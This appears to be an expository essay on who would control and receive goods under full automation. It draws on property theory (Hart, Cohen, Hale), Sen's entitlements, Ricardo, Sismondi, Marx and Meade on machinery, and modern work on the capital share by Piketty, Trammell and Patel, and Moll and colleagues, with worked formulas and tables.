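# Who would receive goods after automation: ownership of the means of production and the concern about capital owners

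## What does owning the means of production let someone do?

The means of production are the things other than labour that people need to make goods: land, minerals, energy, buildings, machines, computers and software. In a market economy, private people and companies own much of these, and most other people get goods by working for a wage and spending it. Automation, the use of machines for work that people used to do, could in principle go so far that employers had no reason to pay wages at all. Goods might then be more plentiful than ever, but most people would have lost their usual way of getting them. Economists have worried since the early nineteenth century about who would receive the goods in that case, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have taken up the worry again. The usual fear is that the owners of the machines and materials would decide. Judging that fear requires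 knowing what owners can do, because ownership consists of several powers that do not all matter in the same way.

### Capital, money and the shares of income

Capital means productive assets that yield an income to their owner, such as a lorry, a copper mine or a data centre. A bank balance, like a share certificate, is instead a claim, and its holder can turn it into bread or machinery only if somebody agrees to sell. If every bank balance in a country doubled overnight, the bakeries could bake no more bread than before. The difference between money and capital hardly matters in ordinary life, since sellers of almost everything accept money. But one fear about automation is that owners might not want to sell, and then a person with an oven and flour would be much better placed than a person with savings.

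Economists split total income into a labour share, which goes to people for their work, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of productive assets as profit, rent or interest. Suppose a country has an income of 100 and 60 of it goes in wages. If income then triples while the labour share falls to 30 per cent, workers receive 90, half as much again as before, and owners go from 40 to 210. So a falling labour share need not make workers poorer. It does make a person's income depend more on what he or she owns. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, expect that a large rise in the capital share would greatly increase inequality even if many well-paid jobs survived. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the full range of human work, with robots included.)

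In the limiting case of full automation, machines can do every task that production requires, including making more machines, so labour is no longer a bottleneck. People might still choose to work, but no owner would need them to.

### The parts of ownership

The owner of a field may plough it, keep others off it, rent it out and sell it. These are separate rights, and different people often hold them. A tenant uses a house while the landlord collects the rent. A saver may receive dividends from shares that carry no vote. Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, distinguished owning an asset from owning its returns with the example of the chief executive of General Motors, whose pay moved with the company's results without making him a significant owner.

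Oliver Hart, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize for this work, was mainly interested in a further power, the right to decide matters that a lease or sale contract leaves open. No contract covers everything that may happen, so somebody must make these decisions. Hart, with Sanford Grossman in 1986 and John Moore in 1990, proposed that ownership is this right, which they called residual control. If a tenant's friend moves in and hates the colour of the bedroom, the tenant has to persuade the landlord to repaint, but if the paint starts to peel, the tenant can probably insist. So the owner's power has limits, which *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm* lists as prior contract, custom and law.

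The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) explains that whoever has the right to decide what a contract leaves open has more bargaining power and gets a better deal once there is output to divide. Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) describes the same power as a right to refuse to trade unless an earlier contract is in place.

In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) described a power plant built next to a coal mine, whose owner signs a long-term contract with the mine for the quantity, quality and price of coal. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, but the contract does not mention it. Coal with a lot of ash is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn. The mine's owner can now demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, which economists call hold-up, because bringing coal from elsewhere would be very expensive for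 the plant. The plant's owner could have protected against this by buying the mine in advance. That would have given them the power to order the mine's manager to dig cleaner coal, and to dismiss a manager who refused.

Hart added that buying the mine would not be worth much if the manager were indispensable, since the manager could demand a huge raise for carrying out the order. Owning the mine gives control over it only to the extent that the people who run it are replaceable. Owners' need for human skill has always put some limit on what they can do with their property. If a mine needed no staff, nobody inside it could hold out against the owner, so full automation would give owners more bargaining power, provided the machines kept obeying whoever held title.

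The theory comes from the study of firms that deal with one another, and the basic models assume that both sides have money to bargain with. A power plant in a weak position can buy the mine, but a person with neither wages nor savings has no such option, so the models probably understate how lopsided that person's bargain could be.

### The right to exclude as power over people

Two American writers of the 1920s had already looked at ownership from the position of people who own nothing. In *Property and Sovereignty*, a lecture to law students, the philosopher Morris Cohen (1927) started from the idea that a property right is a relation between an owner and other people over a thing. The law directly helps me only to keep others from using what is mine, and doesn't guarantee that I can use it myself. Cohen therefore took the right to exclude as the essence of private property. Anyone who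 wants the food, house or plough that I legally own must get my consent, and if my neighbour needs it to live, I can make them do what I want. In Cohen's words, "dominion over things is also imperium over our fellow human beings", where *imperium* is the Roman term for a prince's rule over people.

Cohen then considered a court ruling that lets a gas company charge enough to earn 6 per cent on the money invested in it. The ruling protects what the company already has and also gives it part of what people have yet to produce. Owners of revenue-producing property thus hold something like a power to tax. Cohen did not reject private property for this reason, since every society needs some form of government, but concluded that people should judge property law by the standards they apply to any other form of government.

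In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), the law professor Robert Hale reviewed a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who held that a government protecting property merely stops people from using force against owners. Hale replied that the law also stops people who use no force, and he considered what it leaves open to a person without property. That person must eat. No law forbids eating in general, but property law forbids eating any actual food unless its owner agrees, and owners seldom give food away. Growing food requires land, and all the land in a settled country has an owner. Making goods for sale requires equipment, which also belongs to somebody. The person is left with working for an owner on terms the owner will accept.

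In Hale's account, owners cannot dictate whatever they like, because customers can withhold their cash and workers can withhold their labour. Employers pay high wages to keep workers from doing so. Incomes therefore depend on how much damage each party could do by withholding what it contributes. Hale noted that even workers without this power would get enough to live on, just as a man feeds his horses, because they work badly when hungry.

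Under full automation, workers would lose most of the bargaining power this account gives them. Their threat to stop work would lose its force because nobody would need the work. Customers could threaten to withhold their money only while they had some, and most of them now get it from wages. Owners would not even have a productive reason to feed people as they would feed a working horse, since those people's labour would be of no use. Hale did not have full automation in mind, but extending his account to it shows how much of the present balance between owners and others depends on the need for labour.

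### Does an offer of trade take anything away?

Defenders of markets reply that an offer to sell adds an option without removing any. If a baker offers me a loaf at a price I dislike, I can refuse and be no worse off than if the baker had baked nothing. By the same reasoning, the owner of an automated factory would leave others no worse off, whether the owner sells its products or declines to.

The reply is strongest for things that would not exist without their owner. Cohen conceded that there was a good prima facie case that private ownership increases output, but pointed out that making land private does not increase its supply. The same is true of ore in the ground. Someone whom the law keeps off a field loses an option they had before anyone owned it, while someone who cannot use a newly built robot has usually lost nothing, although the robot will contain metal from a mine that somebody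 owns.

Hale's own answer concerned the line between threats and promises. If a driver told a pedestrian that he would take care to brake for her on the road only if she paid him a thousand dollars, most people would call that a threat, even though he threatens only to refrain from acting, because drivers have a duty to brake. Whether a refusal takes something away from a person therefore depends on what that person was already owed, and what owners owe to others is the matter in dispute. The reply about added options is right about the trade if we accept that the baker owns the bread, but it doesn't settle who should own the bakery.

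In *Are Markets Coercive?*, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski makes a better objection, which is that Hale's argument covers too much. My right to refuse an operation or keep both my kidneys is also a state-enforced right to exclude others, and it also limits what they can do. If that is coercion, then coercion is everywhere, and calling an arrangement coercive doesn't identify what is wrong with it. Hale more or less accepted this. He wrote that calling an act coercive does not condemn it, and that handing a factory from its owner to public officials would only transfer the power to constrain people. His analysis is therefore useful for judging how much power an owner has, which depends on how badly people need the good and how many others could supply it. The seller in Hale's example of a five-cent bag of peanuts has little power, because a customer can go without the peanuts or buy them elsewhere.

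Cohen's comparison of owners with rulers also has critics. In *Property and Sovereignty: How to Tell the Difference*, the philosopher Arthur Ripstein grants that owners and rulers both get to tell others what to do, but argues that their authority differs in scope and that confusing the two does harm. Merrill, in *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience*, accepts that property and political sovereignty are alternative forms of government but denies that one simply grows as the other shrinks. Owners who want strong rights against strangers and trading partners need a good deal of help from the state. Picturing the owners of automated factories as independent rulers can obscure this dependence.

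### Ways of getting food

*Poverty and Famines* (Sen, 1981) offers a way to list what else could give people a claim on goods if wages disappeared. The economist Amartya Sen argues that starvation means some people don't have enough food, which can happen even when food is plentiful. He therefore proposes studying each person's entitlement, the goods that person can lawfully command. Entitlements form chains. I own this loaf because I bought it with my money; I own the money because I sold an umbrella; I own the umbrella because I made it, with my labour, from bamboo on my land; and I own the land because my father left it to me. Sen meant this to describe how ownership works and did not claim that the result is just.

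In a market economy, people mostly own what they get by trade, what they produce with resources they own or hire, their own labour power and what it earns them, and what others willingly give or bequeath to them. A person's exchange entitlement is the set of all the combinations of goods they could obtain by trade and production, starting from what they have. Without charity, a person starves when none of these combinations includes enough food. Sen developed the idea in studies of famines, but it applies to automation with little change.

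Under full automation, people would still legally own their labour power, but they could no longer sell it. This would hurt most people badly because, as Sen wrote in *Hunger and Entitlements*, the ability to work is almost the only substantial asset they have. People who owned something else, such as a house or some shares, could still trade, though they could sell a house only once. Anyone with land or machines could still produce goods, and this might become easier as machines improved. People without property could do none of these things and would depend on what others chose to give and what the state provided.

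The state can play a large part in who receives goods. Sen counted social security benefits as part of a person's exchange entitlement, and argued that these benefits, rather than high average incomes, prevented famine in Britain and America at a time of heavy unemployment. By that argument, people without property under full automation would be in the same position as the unemployed in 1981, except that there would be far more of them and no wage-earners paying the taxes that fund the benefits.

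### Income, terms of sale and the power to overrule

The concern about capital owners usually combines three claims: that owners would receive nearly all income, that they could set harsh terms of sale or refuse to sell, and that nobody else could overrule them. Each can be true without the others, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the rest.

Owners could receive almost all income before tax even if none of them could dictate to anyone. For example, thousands of owners might compete to sell bread at close to its cost, while the state taxed them and paid everybody a universal basic income, a regular sum in cash. Trammell and Ho make a related distinction between receiving the income from capital and controlling the capital. A basic income gives citizens money, but they can influence companies only by voting for lawmakers. Universal basic capital, which gives each person productive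 assets such as shares, can also give them votes in the companies.

A seller can impose harsh terms only if it has market power, which is the ability to keep the price above cost because buyers have few alternatives. The owner of the only well in a dry district has this power even in a country where workers receive 90 per cent of national income and the well brings in a tiny part of the rest. Whether the owner could use it would depend on whether a council or a court could cap the price.

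The state can also lose its power to overrule owners when machines have not replaced workers and no single employer has bought up the country's factories. Cohen discussed an example from his time, in which the United States Supreme Court decided that the state had no right to prohibit contracts for wages below subsistence. The judges had read the word "property" in the Constitution broadly enough to put those wages beyond the legislature's reach. Cohen thought the decision transferred some of the state's sovereignty to private employers.

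## What did earlier economists expect from machines that replace workers?

In "On Machinery", a chapter added in 1821 to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, the English economist David Ricardo concluded that replacing human labour with machines was often very harmful to workers. He had previously believed that labour-saving machines benefited everybody, apart from the trouble of moving to new jobs, and few economists of his time questioned this. He had reasoned that if a machine quadrupled the output of stockings while people wanted only twice as many, some stocking-makers would have to leave the trade, but the capital that had employed them would still exist, and its owner would hire them to make something else. Wages would hold up while goods became cheaper. Ricardo still thought that machines benefited landlords and capitalists.

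### The machine and the fund for wages

His example is a capitalist who farms and also manufactures necessities, with a capital of £20,000. Buildings and tools make up £7,000 of this, and the other £13,000 is food and necessities to support the workers for a year. The capitalist pays the workers £13,000 in wages, which they use to buy these goods from him. By the end of the year they have produced new goods worth £15,000. The capitalist sets aside £13,000 of these for the next year's workers and consumes the other £2,000, a profit of 10 per cent on his capital.

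One year he has half the workers build a machine. He pays everyone the usual wages, but at the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 worth of food and necessities. The machine, goods, buildings and tools are together worth £22,000, the same as in any other year, so he is no poorer. But after he consumes his usual £2,000, he has only £5,500 left to employ workers.

| £ | Before | Year of building | After |
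|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | 13,000 | 13,000 | 5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | 15,000 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Profit | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

More than half the workers are now redundant. With the machine's help, the others need to produce only £7,500 worth of goods a year to cover their own wages and the same profit. Ricardo called the whole output the gross produce, and what was left for profit and rent the net produce. He had previously assumed that they rose together. Here the gross produce halves while the net produce stays the same, so the capitalist is no worse off. The capital "was still in being", as the old argument held, but most of what used to pay wages has been turned into a machine and can no longer support workers.

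It is not obvious why anyone would build a machine that leaves profit unchanged. Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, looked for assumptions that make the example work with exactly these numbers. In their version, the machine suits only one kind of land, better than the worst land in use. A farmer expects extra profit from it at the current rent, but once the machine is running, the landlord can raise the rent and take the gain. They also found that if landlords spent an extra £8,250 of rent on a luxury that workers made by hand, £7,500 would go to wages, replacing all the lost jobs.

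Ricardo used the case of a clothier to explain why the food that workers ate would no longer be produced after a machine replaced them. The clothier trades cloth to farmers for corn, which he gives to his workers as wages. When a machine takes over most of the work, he makes less cloth and wants less corn. The farmers grew that corn only to get cloth, so they now use their capital to make cloth themselves or lend it to someone who will. The dismissed workers have nothing to pay with, so nobody grows the corn that would have fed them. This can happen without ill will, monopoly or any refusal to sell to them, as long as owners produce what people with something to offer want to buy.

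Ricardo did not want readers to conclude that the state should discourage machinery. He wrote that inventions come gradually, so machines mostly absorb newly saved capital and seldom take capital that already pays wages. The demand for labour keeps growing, though more slowly than capital. Cheaper goods also let owners save more out of the same income, and these savings would soon create a larger fund for wages than the machine had used up. If a country kept machines out, capital would go abroad and employ nobody at home, whereas a machine at home needed people to build and work it.

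These arguments are reasonable for the machines of 1821, but they all assume that new capital needs at least some workers. Under full automation, owners could save as much as they liked and invest all of it in their own country without hiring anyone.

Towards the end of the chapter, Ricardo added a case that is closer to full automation. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that he would get a larger crop if he used the food of fifty of them to feed horses instead. Here even the gross produce can rise while the demand for labour falls, because the horses do the men's work and eat their food. The men might still find work in manufacturing or as servants if the farmer's income grew enough. Workers therefore had an interest in how the rich spent their money. A landlord who spends £10,000 on furniture employs the people who make it. If he spends the same sum on food and clothing for servants,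 he employs about as many people to make those goods, and the servants as well.

### Whose income counts as a nation's wealth?

The capitalist in this example does not care how many people he employs so long as his profit is safe. Ricardo had applied the same reasoning to a whole country in an earlier chapter, which Karl Marx quoted at length in *Theories of Surplus Value*. Ricardo argued that if rents and profits were the same, it did not matter whether the nation had ten or twelve million inhabitants, because taxes, savings and armies all came out of net income. He conceded in a note that he had perhaps put this too strongly, since workers usually received somewhat more than they needed to live on.

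The Genevan historian and economist Sismondi, in *Political Economy*, rejected this way of measuring success. He defined the subject as the study of how government could help the greatest number of people in a state share in the highest degree of physical happiness. By this standard, a machine that preserves profits but makes half the workers destitute is a loss. The Marxist economist Rosa Luxemburg later quoted his complaint that people in England had forgotten that the growth of wealth was only an "instrument in procuring the happiness of all".

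Sismondi worked out what the stocking frame, a knitting machine, would do to employment. He supposed that 100,000 women each knit 100 pairs of stockings a year, which sell for five shillings a pair. The stockings bring in £2.5 million, and a fifth of that pays for raw materials, leaving £2 million, or £20 for each knitter. With frames, 1,000 workers can make the same number of stockings and sell them for four shillings and sixpence a pair. Consumers could then save £250,000, enough to support 12,500 of the dismissed knitters. But he thought they would keep spending five shillings a pair and wear slightly finer stockings. This would employ another hundred stocking-makers, and a further hundred people would build and repair the frames, so 1,200 people would live on a sum that had supported 100,000.

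If raw materials cost the same as before and the 1,200 workers earn £20 each, the calculation leaves nearly £2 million a year unaccounted for. That money presumably goes to the owners of the frames and factories, who would have to spend or invest it, and either might employ people. Sismondi replied in general terms that one rich manufacturer's luxuries did less for industry than the comfortable living of the hundred households he had displaced. It is also hard to explain why the price would fall by only a tenth if a hundred people can build and maintain all the frames, since rival manufacturers ought to buy their own frames and undercut one another.

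His answer, as Halévy (1933) explains in *Sismondi*, was that competition would not work this way. Established manufacturers have sunk money in their old equipment and are slow to scrap it, whereas the inventor of a better process can easily enlarge his factory. He cuts his price, ruins his rivals and ends up controlling the market. The knitters would then lose income while one seller gained market power. But this need not happen in every trade, and the stocking calculation shows only how much money would be at stake if it did.

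Sismondi thought some machines did workers no harm. A machine that made stockings affordable to people who had never worn them, for example, extended the market. He believed this process was coming to an end because "the whole civilized world is but one market" and had almost all the customers it was going to get. He was badly wrong, since people went on finding new things to buy for the next two centuries. His description of unemployment in a rich country has held up better. A dismissed artisan "is still surrounded with riches" and sees the food he needs at every step, so he blames other people for his hunger, while a hunter who finds no game can blame only nature. Sen's later account of famine starts from the same observation.

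### Losing the tools as well as the job

Marx admired Ricardo's honesty in changing his mind but thought his new argument still left out much of the damage. Ricardo assumed that machines enter trades in which capitalists already employ wage workers. But the power loom first displaced weavers who owned their looms, and threshing and sowing machines often displaced small peasants who worked their own plots. These people lost both their work and their capital, because a hand loom that cannot compete earns nothing. Owning means of production therefore protects people from automation only if what they own keeps its value when the new machines arrive.

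Marx also denied that workers suffer only when gross produce falls. It could fall in farming, as when horses eat the corn that used to feed men, but factories normally produce more goods after they mechanise. He gave the example of the English hand-loom weavers, who were slowly starving while the production and export of cotton cloth increased enormously. The price of the food they could no longer afford might fall so that other people ate more of it, or merchants might export more or import less. He argued that a fund for wages has no natural connection with the particular people who used to live on it. A growing economy therefore does not guarantee that workers displaced by automation will be fed.

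Marx used Ricardo's figures to show that building the machines could not employ all the workers they displaced. Suppose that a machine costs £5,000, lasts a year and replaces a hundred men who earn £50 each. Its price has to include the machine-maker's profit, which at 10 per cent leaves about £4,545 for costs. Even if all of that went on wages, it would employ only 91 men, and some of it must go on raw materials and worn-out equipment. If building the machine took as much labour as it saved, its maker could not earn a profit at a price buyers would pay.

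Workers displaced by machines form what Marx called a reserve army. They compete with employed workers for jobs, which makes it harder for anyone to hold out for better pay and so gives employers more power. Industry can also hire them when trade booms. Marx accepted that in the long run displaced labour finds openings in new or growing trades, but he thought this helped the next generation more than the people who had lost their jobs.

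His predictions about wages were much less accurate. In the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848, he and Friedrich Engels predicted that workers would sink deeper into poverty as industry advanced, but British wages came to buy far more. Machines raised the output of the people who worked with them, and employers had to compete for those people. A reserve army can slow this process, but it evidently did not stop it. This history is only weak evidence about full automation, because wages rose while there was still plenty of work that machines could not do.

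In the *Grundrisse*, notebooks from 1857 and 1858, Marx did imagine an economy that had almost run out of such work. Output would depend mainly on science and the machines that embodied it, and workers would watch over and regulate the process. He thought capitalism could not survive this, because it would keep reducing the labour needed for production while still measuring wealth by labour time. Production for exchange would break down, and people would have free time to develop themselves.

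### Mauritius and automated Britain

A century later the British economist James Meade (1964), in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, considered a less hopeful outcome, in which the economic system survives and the owners keep collecting the income. His model for this future was Mauritius, a poor and crowded island that depended on sugar. Rich estate owners, mostly of French origin, held the sugar factories and most of the best land, and comparatively poor people, mostly of Indian origin, worked for them. After malaria was eliminated in 1946–47, the death rate fell from about 44 to 14 per thousand while the birth rate did not change. Meade expected the number of workers to grow by half within fifteen years, with no increase in land.

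Wages in such a place show employers how scarce labour is, but they also determine how well workers live, and these two effects conflict. A sugar estate, for instance, will weed its cane by hand rather than with imported chemicals only if labour is cheap. Wages would therefore have to be very low for everyone to have work and for the island to get the most from its land. If there were so many people that another worker would add nothing to output, the efficient wage would be zero. The island would then produce as much as it could, but all its income would go to property owners. Between 1956 and 1959, however, trade unions raised sugar wages by about 45 per cent while the cost of living stayed constant. Meade found this natural, given how well the estates were doing, but believed it would reduce employment on the island.

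Meade thought that automation might put a rich country in the same position, because a competitive wage depends on what one more worker would add, which can be far less than the average output per worker. Suppose a hundred people in a bakery tend machines that produce 1,000 loaves a day, and one more person would add a single loaf. Output per worker is ten loaves, but the wage will be about one loaf, and the owner keeps the other 900. Better machines could raise the average to fifty loaves without raising the wage. He argued that wages could even fall if new machines needed fewer people than were entering the workforce or losing their jobs as old machines wore out. The rest would have to take whatever work was left, such as domestic service.

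Meade considered this possible but not certain. If it happened, Britain would become "a wealthy edition of Mauritius", with a few immensely rich owners, a small staff in the automated industries, and a mass of badly paid butlers, footmen and kitchen maids. He called this prospect hideous and named it the Brave New Capitalists' Paradise. Ricardo had recommended that the rich spend their money on servants, because he thought this did the most for employment.

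### A formula for the share of the rich

How much of a country's income would the richest people receive if work brought in less of it? Meade answered with a simple formula. Let q be the share of all personal income that people earn by working, so that 1 − q is the share that comes from property. Take some group at the top, such as the 5 per cent of people with the highest incomes, and let p be its share of all property income and l its share of all earnings. Then the group's share of total income, i, is

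i = p(1 − q) + lq

Meade estimated that the richest 5 per cent in Britain in 1959 received 66 per cent of property income and 17 per cent of earnings. He put q, the share of all income that comes from earnings, at roughly 85 per cent, so the group received 0.66 × 15 + 0.17 × 85, or about 24 per cent of all income. If automation lowered q to 75 per cent and changed nothing else, the group would receive 29 per cent. The first three rows of the table are Meade's results, before tax, and the others apply his formula to lower values of q.

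| Share of income from work (q) | Richest 1% receive | Richest 5% receive | Richest 10% receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 19% | 29% |
| 85% | 12% | 24% | 34% |
| 75% | 16% | 29% | 38% |
| 60% | 22% | 37% | 45% |
| 40% | 31% | 46% | 55% |
| 20% | 39% | 56% | 64% |
| 0% | 47% | 66% | 73% |

As earnings fall as a share of total income, the distribution of income depends more on who owns property. If that share reached zero, property owners would by definition receive all income. Whether that meant a few people or nearly everybody would depend entirely on how property income was distributed. If every citizen held an equal amount of property with an equal return, the richest 5 per cent would receive 5 per cent of income even under full automation.

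The lower rows probably understate the concentration that 1959 ownership would have produced. The 66 per cent figure refers to people with the highest total incomes, some of whom, such as successful surgeons, were rich because of their work. Without earnings, they would drop out of the top group and people with more property would replace them. Meade reported that the 5 per cent with the largest property incomes received 92 per cent of all income from property, so 92 is the correct figure to use in the formula, rather than 66, when q is zero. It was higher than the top 5 per cent's share of wealth, about 75 per cent, because large fortunes earned better returns than small ones.

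Meade acknowledged that his value for q was rough. Property income was only 7.1 per cent of the personal income reported in tax returns, but the returns left out much of it, including profits that companies kept and the benefit of living in one's own house. After correcting for such gaps, he arrived at about 16 per cent. Even with this higher figure, the great bulk of personal income in Britain still came from work after more than a century of mechanisation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines had been steadily reducing the share of income that came from wages.

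He also pointed out that part of what people earn is a return on their education. By the figures he quoted, the money invested in people's education in the United States in 1957 made up 40 per cent of the combined value of education and man-made physical wealth. Many people who own no shares or land therefore own some capital in the form of education. But they can earn from it only by working, and machines that did the work of a trained person would make the training worthless as a source of income, much as the power loom made the hand loom worthless.

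Meade discussed four remedies, which he called a Trade Union State, a Welfare State, a Property-Owning Democracy and a Socialist State. In the Trade Union State, unions or the law would set a minimum wage. If it covered only the automated industries, a privileged group would hold the few good jobs and everybody else would compete for the rest at lower pay. If it covered all work, many people would have no job. Limits on working hours could share the jobs out, but they would also stop people from selling each other services when both sides wanted to trade.

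The Welfare State would tax the rich to support the poor and let wages fall as low as efficiency required. Meade preferred this to a minimum wage but feared that the necessary tax rates would discourage work, saving and risk-taking. The Welfare State would also leave property in the same hands. A person with property can live on it for a time and so "can snap his fingers" at an employer or an official, while a person without any must keep satisfying one or the other. Meade therefore thought that unequal property meant unequal power even where taxes had made incomes fairly equal. In a Property-Owning Democracy, citizens would hold roughly equal amounts of private property. In a Socialist State, the government would own the property and could pay everyone an equal dividend from the profits. Meade wanted Britain to move some way towards both and keep most of its existing welfare state.

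## Would automation send nearly all income to owners?

Meade's formula takes the share of income that comes from work as given. Economists explain changes in that share by how easily capital can replace labour, which they measure with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of renting machines, and firms respond by using 20 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 5 per cent more, it is 0.5. When the elasticity is above 1, capital and labour are gross substitutes, and the owners' share of income grows as they accumulate capital. When it is below 1, they are gross complements, and the owners' share shrinks as capital accumulates.

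### The capital share in a formula

Economists usually work this out with the CES production function (the letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution). It gives the output Y that a country gets from an amount of capital K and an amount of labour L:

Y = (aK^r + bL^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity, and a and b are constants that set how much each input matters. In competitive markets, firms rent machines until the last one adds only as much output as it costs to rent. With this function, one more unit of capital adds a(Y/K)^(1 − r). Multiplying that by K gives the owners' total income, and dividing by Y gives the capital share, s = a(K/Y)^r. The same steps give a labour share of b(L/Y)^r. Dividing one by the other removes Y:

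s/(1 − s) = (a/b) × (K/L)^r

Suppose owners start with a third of all income, so the ratio of their income to workers' income is 0.5, and capital per worker then rises a hundredfold. If the elasticity is 0.5, r is −1 and the ratio falls to 0.005, so owners get about 0.5 per cent of income. If the elasticity is 2, r is 0.5 and the ratio rises tenfold to 5, so they get about 83 per cent.

| Elasticity | Capital share afterwards | Total output | Wages | Owners' income |
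|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | × 1.5 | × 2.2 | × 0.02 |
| 1 | 33% | × 4.6 | × 4.6 | × 4.6 |
| 2 | 83% | × 16 | × 4 | × 40 |
| Infinite | 98% | × 34 | × 1 | × 100 |

In the top row, owners have a hundred times as much capital but earn a fiftieth of what they did, because most of their machines have nobody to run them. In the third row, the labour share falls from 67 to 17 per cent, but wages still quadruple. In the last row, a machine is a perfect replacement for a worker, so wages do not change and all the extra output goes to owners.

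The example changes only the amount of capital. Automation also changes what machines can do, which in the formula means a different σ, or a larger a and a smaller b. These changes can lower wages, as they did for the hand-loom weavers.

### Piketty and his critics

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that the rich save more of their income than other people and earn better returns, so wealth keeps concentrating until a war, a spendthrift heir or heavy taxation interrupts it. This argument requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1. Below 1, capital's share of income shrinks as the rich accumulate more of it, so their owning most of it matters less for incomes. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel compare the rich to people who own all the oases in a desert. Each can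 gain by digging another, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, they will sell far more water and earn less from it.

Most economists thought Piketty had the past wrong. The capital share in rich countries stayed between about 20 and 40 per cent for a very long time, while capital per worker grew enormously. With an elasticity well above 1, it should have climbed. (An elasticity of 0.5 should have nearly wiped it out, as in the table, and that did not happen either. The usual explanation is that inventions made each hour of work count for more, so the effective amount of labour grew along with the capital.)

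Direct estimates also count against Piketty. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies covering 1961 to 2017, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They add that among countries with the most advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have lower capital shares. If capital could already produce goods without labour, economies could grow just by adding machines, and each improvement in machines would permanently raise the growth rate. But growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady.

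Piketty's evidence came from the middle of the twentieth century, when Britain and France had less capital relative to output than before or since, and the capital share also dipped. If capital and labour were complements, the scarcity of capital should have raised its share. But governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those decades, which could have held down its income. Trammell and Patel also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who redid the calculation without housing, corrected for depreciation and prices, and found that the capital stock and the capital share had moved in opposite directions.

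I find the case against Piketty's history persuasive, but it covers only the machines people have used so far. The elasticity depends on the technology, so studies of lathes and office computers cannot settle its value for a machine that can do a lathe operator's job.

### Why full automation could prove Piketty right

Trammell and Patel conclude that Piketty will probably be right about the future, although he was wrong about the past. An extra lathe is worth little without somebody to operate it, but a robot that can operate, repair and build lathes is still useful when there are already millions like it. Owners could therefore keep accumulating capital without needing more people to use it, and capital's share of income would approach 100 per cent.

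Incomes would then become at least as unequal as wealth. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel expect the coefficient for income to rise above 0.75, because much of what poorer households own is housing, and ordinary houses don't help produce robots or energy.

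They think inequality would settle at a high level, perhaps 0.95, if everyone paid the same tax rate, suffered no sudden losses, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. But they expect saving rates and returns to keep differing, in which case inequality would not settle at any level.

Suppose two families have equal fortunes that earn 10 per cent a year, and one saves 80 per cent of this income while the other saves 40 per cent. Their fortunes grow by 8 and 4 per cent a year. After fifty years the thriftier family is 6.6 times as rich as the other, and after a hundred years about 44 times. In the past, so much saving would have lowered returns and helped families without fortunes by raising wages, but under full automation it would do neither.

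Returns differ partly because some investments have fixed costs. A large investor can pay analysts to study a private company whose value lies in secret technology. A small saver cannot, and usually cannot buy the company's shares either. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. AI might make good financial advice cheap for everyone or make it easier to pool small savings. Trammell and Patel accept that the gap in returns could shrink, but they doubt that it would disappear. They also point out that new fortunes now often go to founders who were not rich before, and that this would end if machines started the companies and existing owners held the machines.

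If labour earned nothing, inheritance would matter more. Today, someone who inherits nothing can work and save, and parents can help by paying for an education. Without income from work, a person's wealth would depend on how much their parents passed on, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn another. Trammell and Patel expect rich families to make more use of trusts that pay heirs an income but stop them from spending the capital.

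The arithmetic of compound growth is correct, but the prediction that inequality would grow forever depends on the same families staying thrifty for generations. If thrifty parents often had extravagant children, family fortunes would rise and fall, and the distribution of wealth could stabilize even though saving rates differed at any given time.

### Automation and the return on wealth

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, built a model in which families do lose their fortunes. In any year, each household has some chance of losing all its wealth and starting again with only its wages. This stands for the various hazards of keeping a fortune, such as an owner who leaves nothing to the next generation. The other households keep saving. The result is a stable distribution of wealth, and automation makes it more unequal by raising the return that owners earn:

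r − d = p × c × s

Here r is the return on wealth, d is the return that would just compensate people for waiting, p is the chance of losing a fortune in a given year, c measures how much people dislike changes in their consumption over time, and s is capital's share of income after depreciation. If p is 4 per cent and c is 2, for example, raising s from 20 to 30 per cent widens the gap between r and d from 1.6 to 2.4 percentage points.

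In the textbook model, this gap is always zero in the long run because people respond to any extra return by saving more until it disappears. Owners end up with more capital but earn the same return on each dollar, and workers get the productivity gains. Moll and colleagues assume that saving responds less strongly. When automation raises firms' demand for capital, part of the gain therefore goes to owners as a permanently higher return. Less reaches workers, so the wages of people whose jobs are automated can stagnate or fall even in the long run.

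The capital share also determines how concentrated incomes are at the top. In the simplest version of the model, the richest fraction q of households with the same wage receives a fraction q^(1 − s) of that group's income, where s is the capital share. With a capital share of 20 per cent, the richest 1 per cent get 2.5 per cent of the income. At 50 per cent they get 10 per cent, and at 90 per cent, far outside the range that Moll and colleagues studied, they would get 63 per cent. A very high capital share would therefore bring extreme inequality even if fortunes regularly disappeared.

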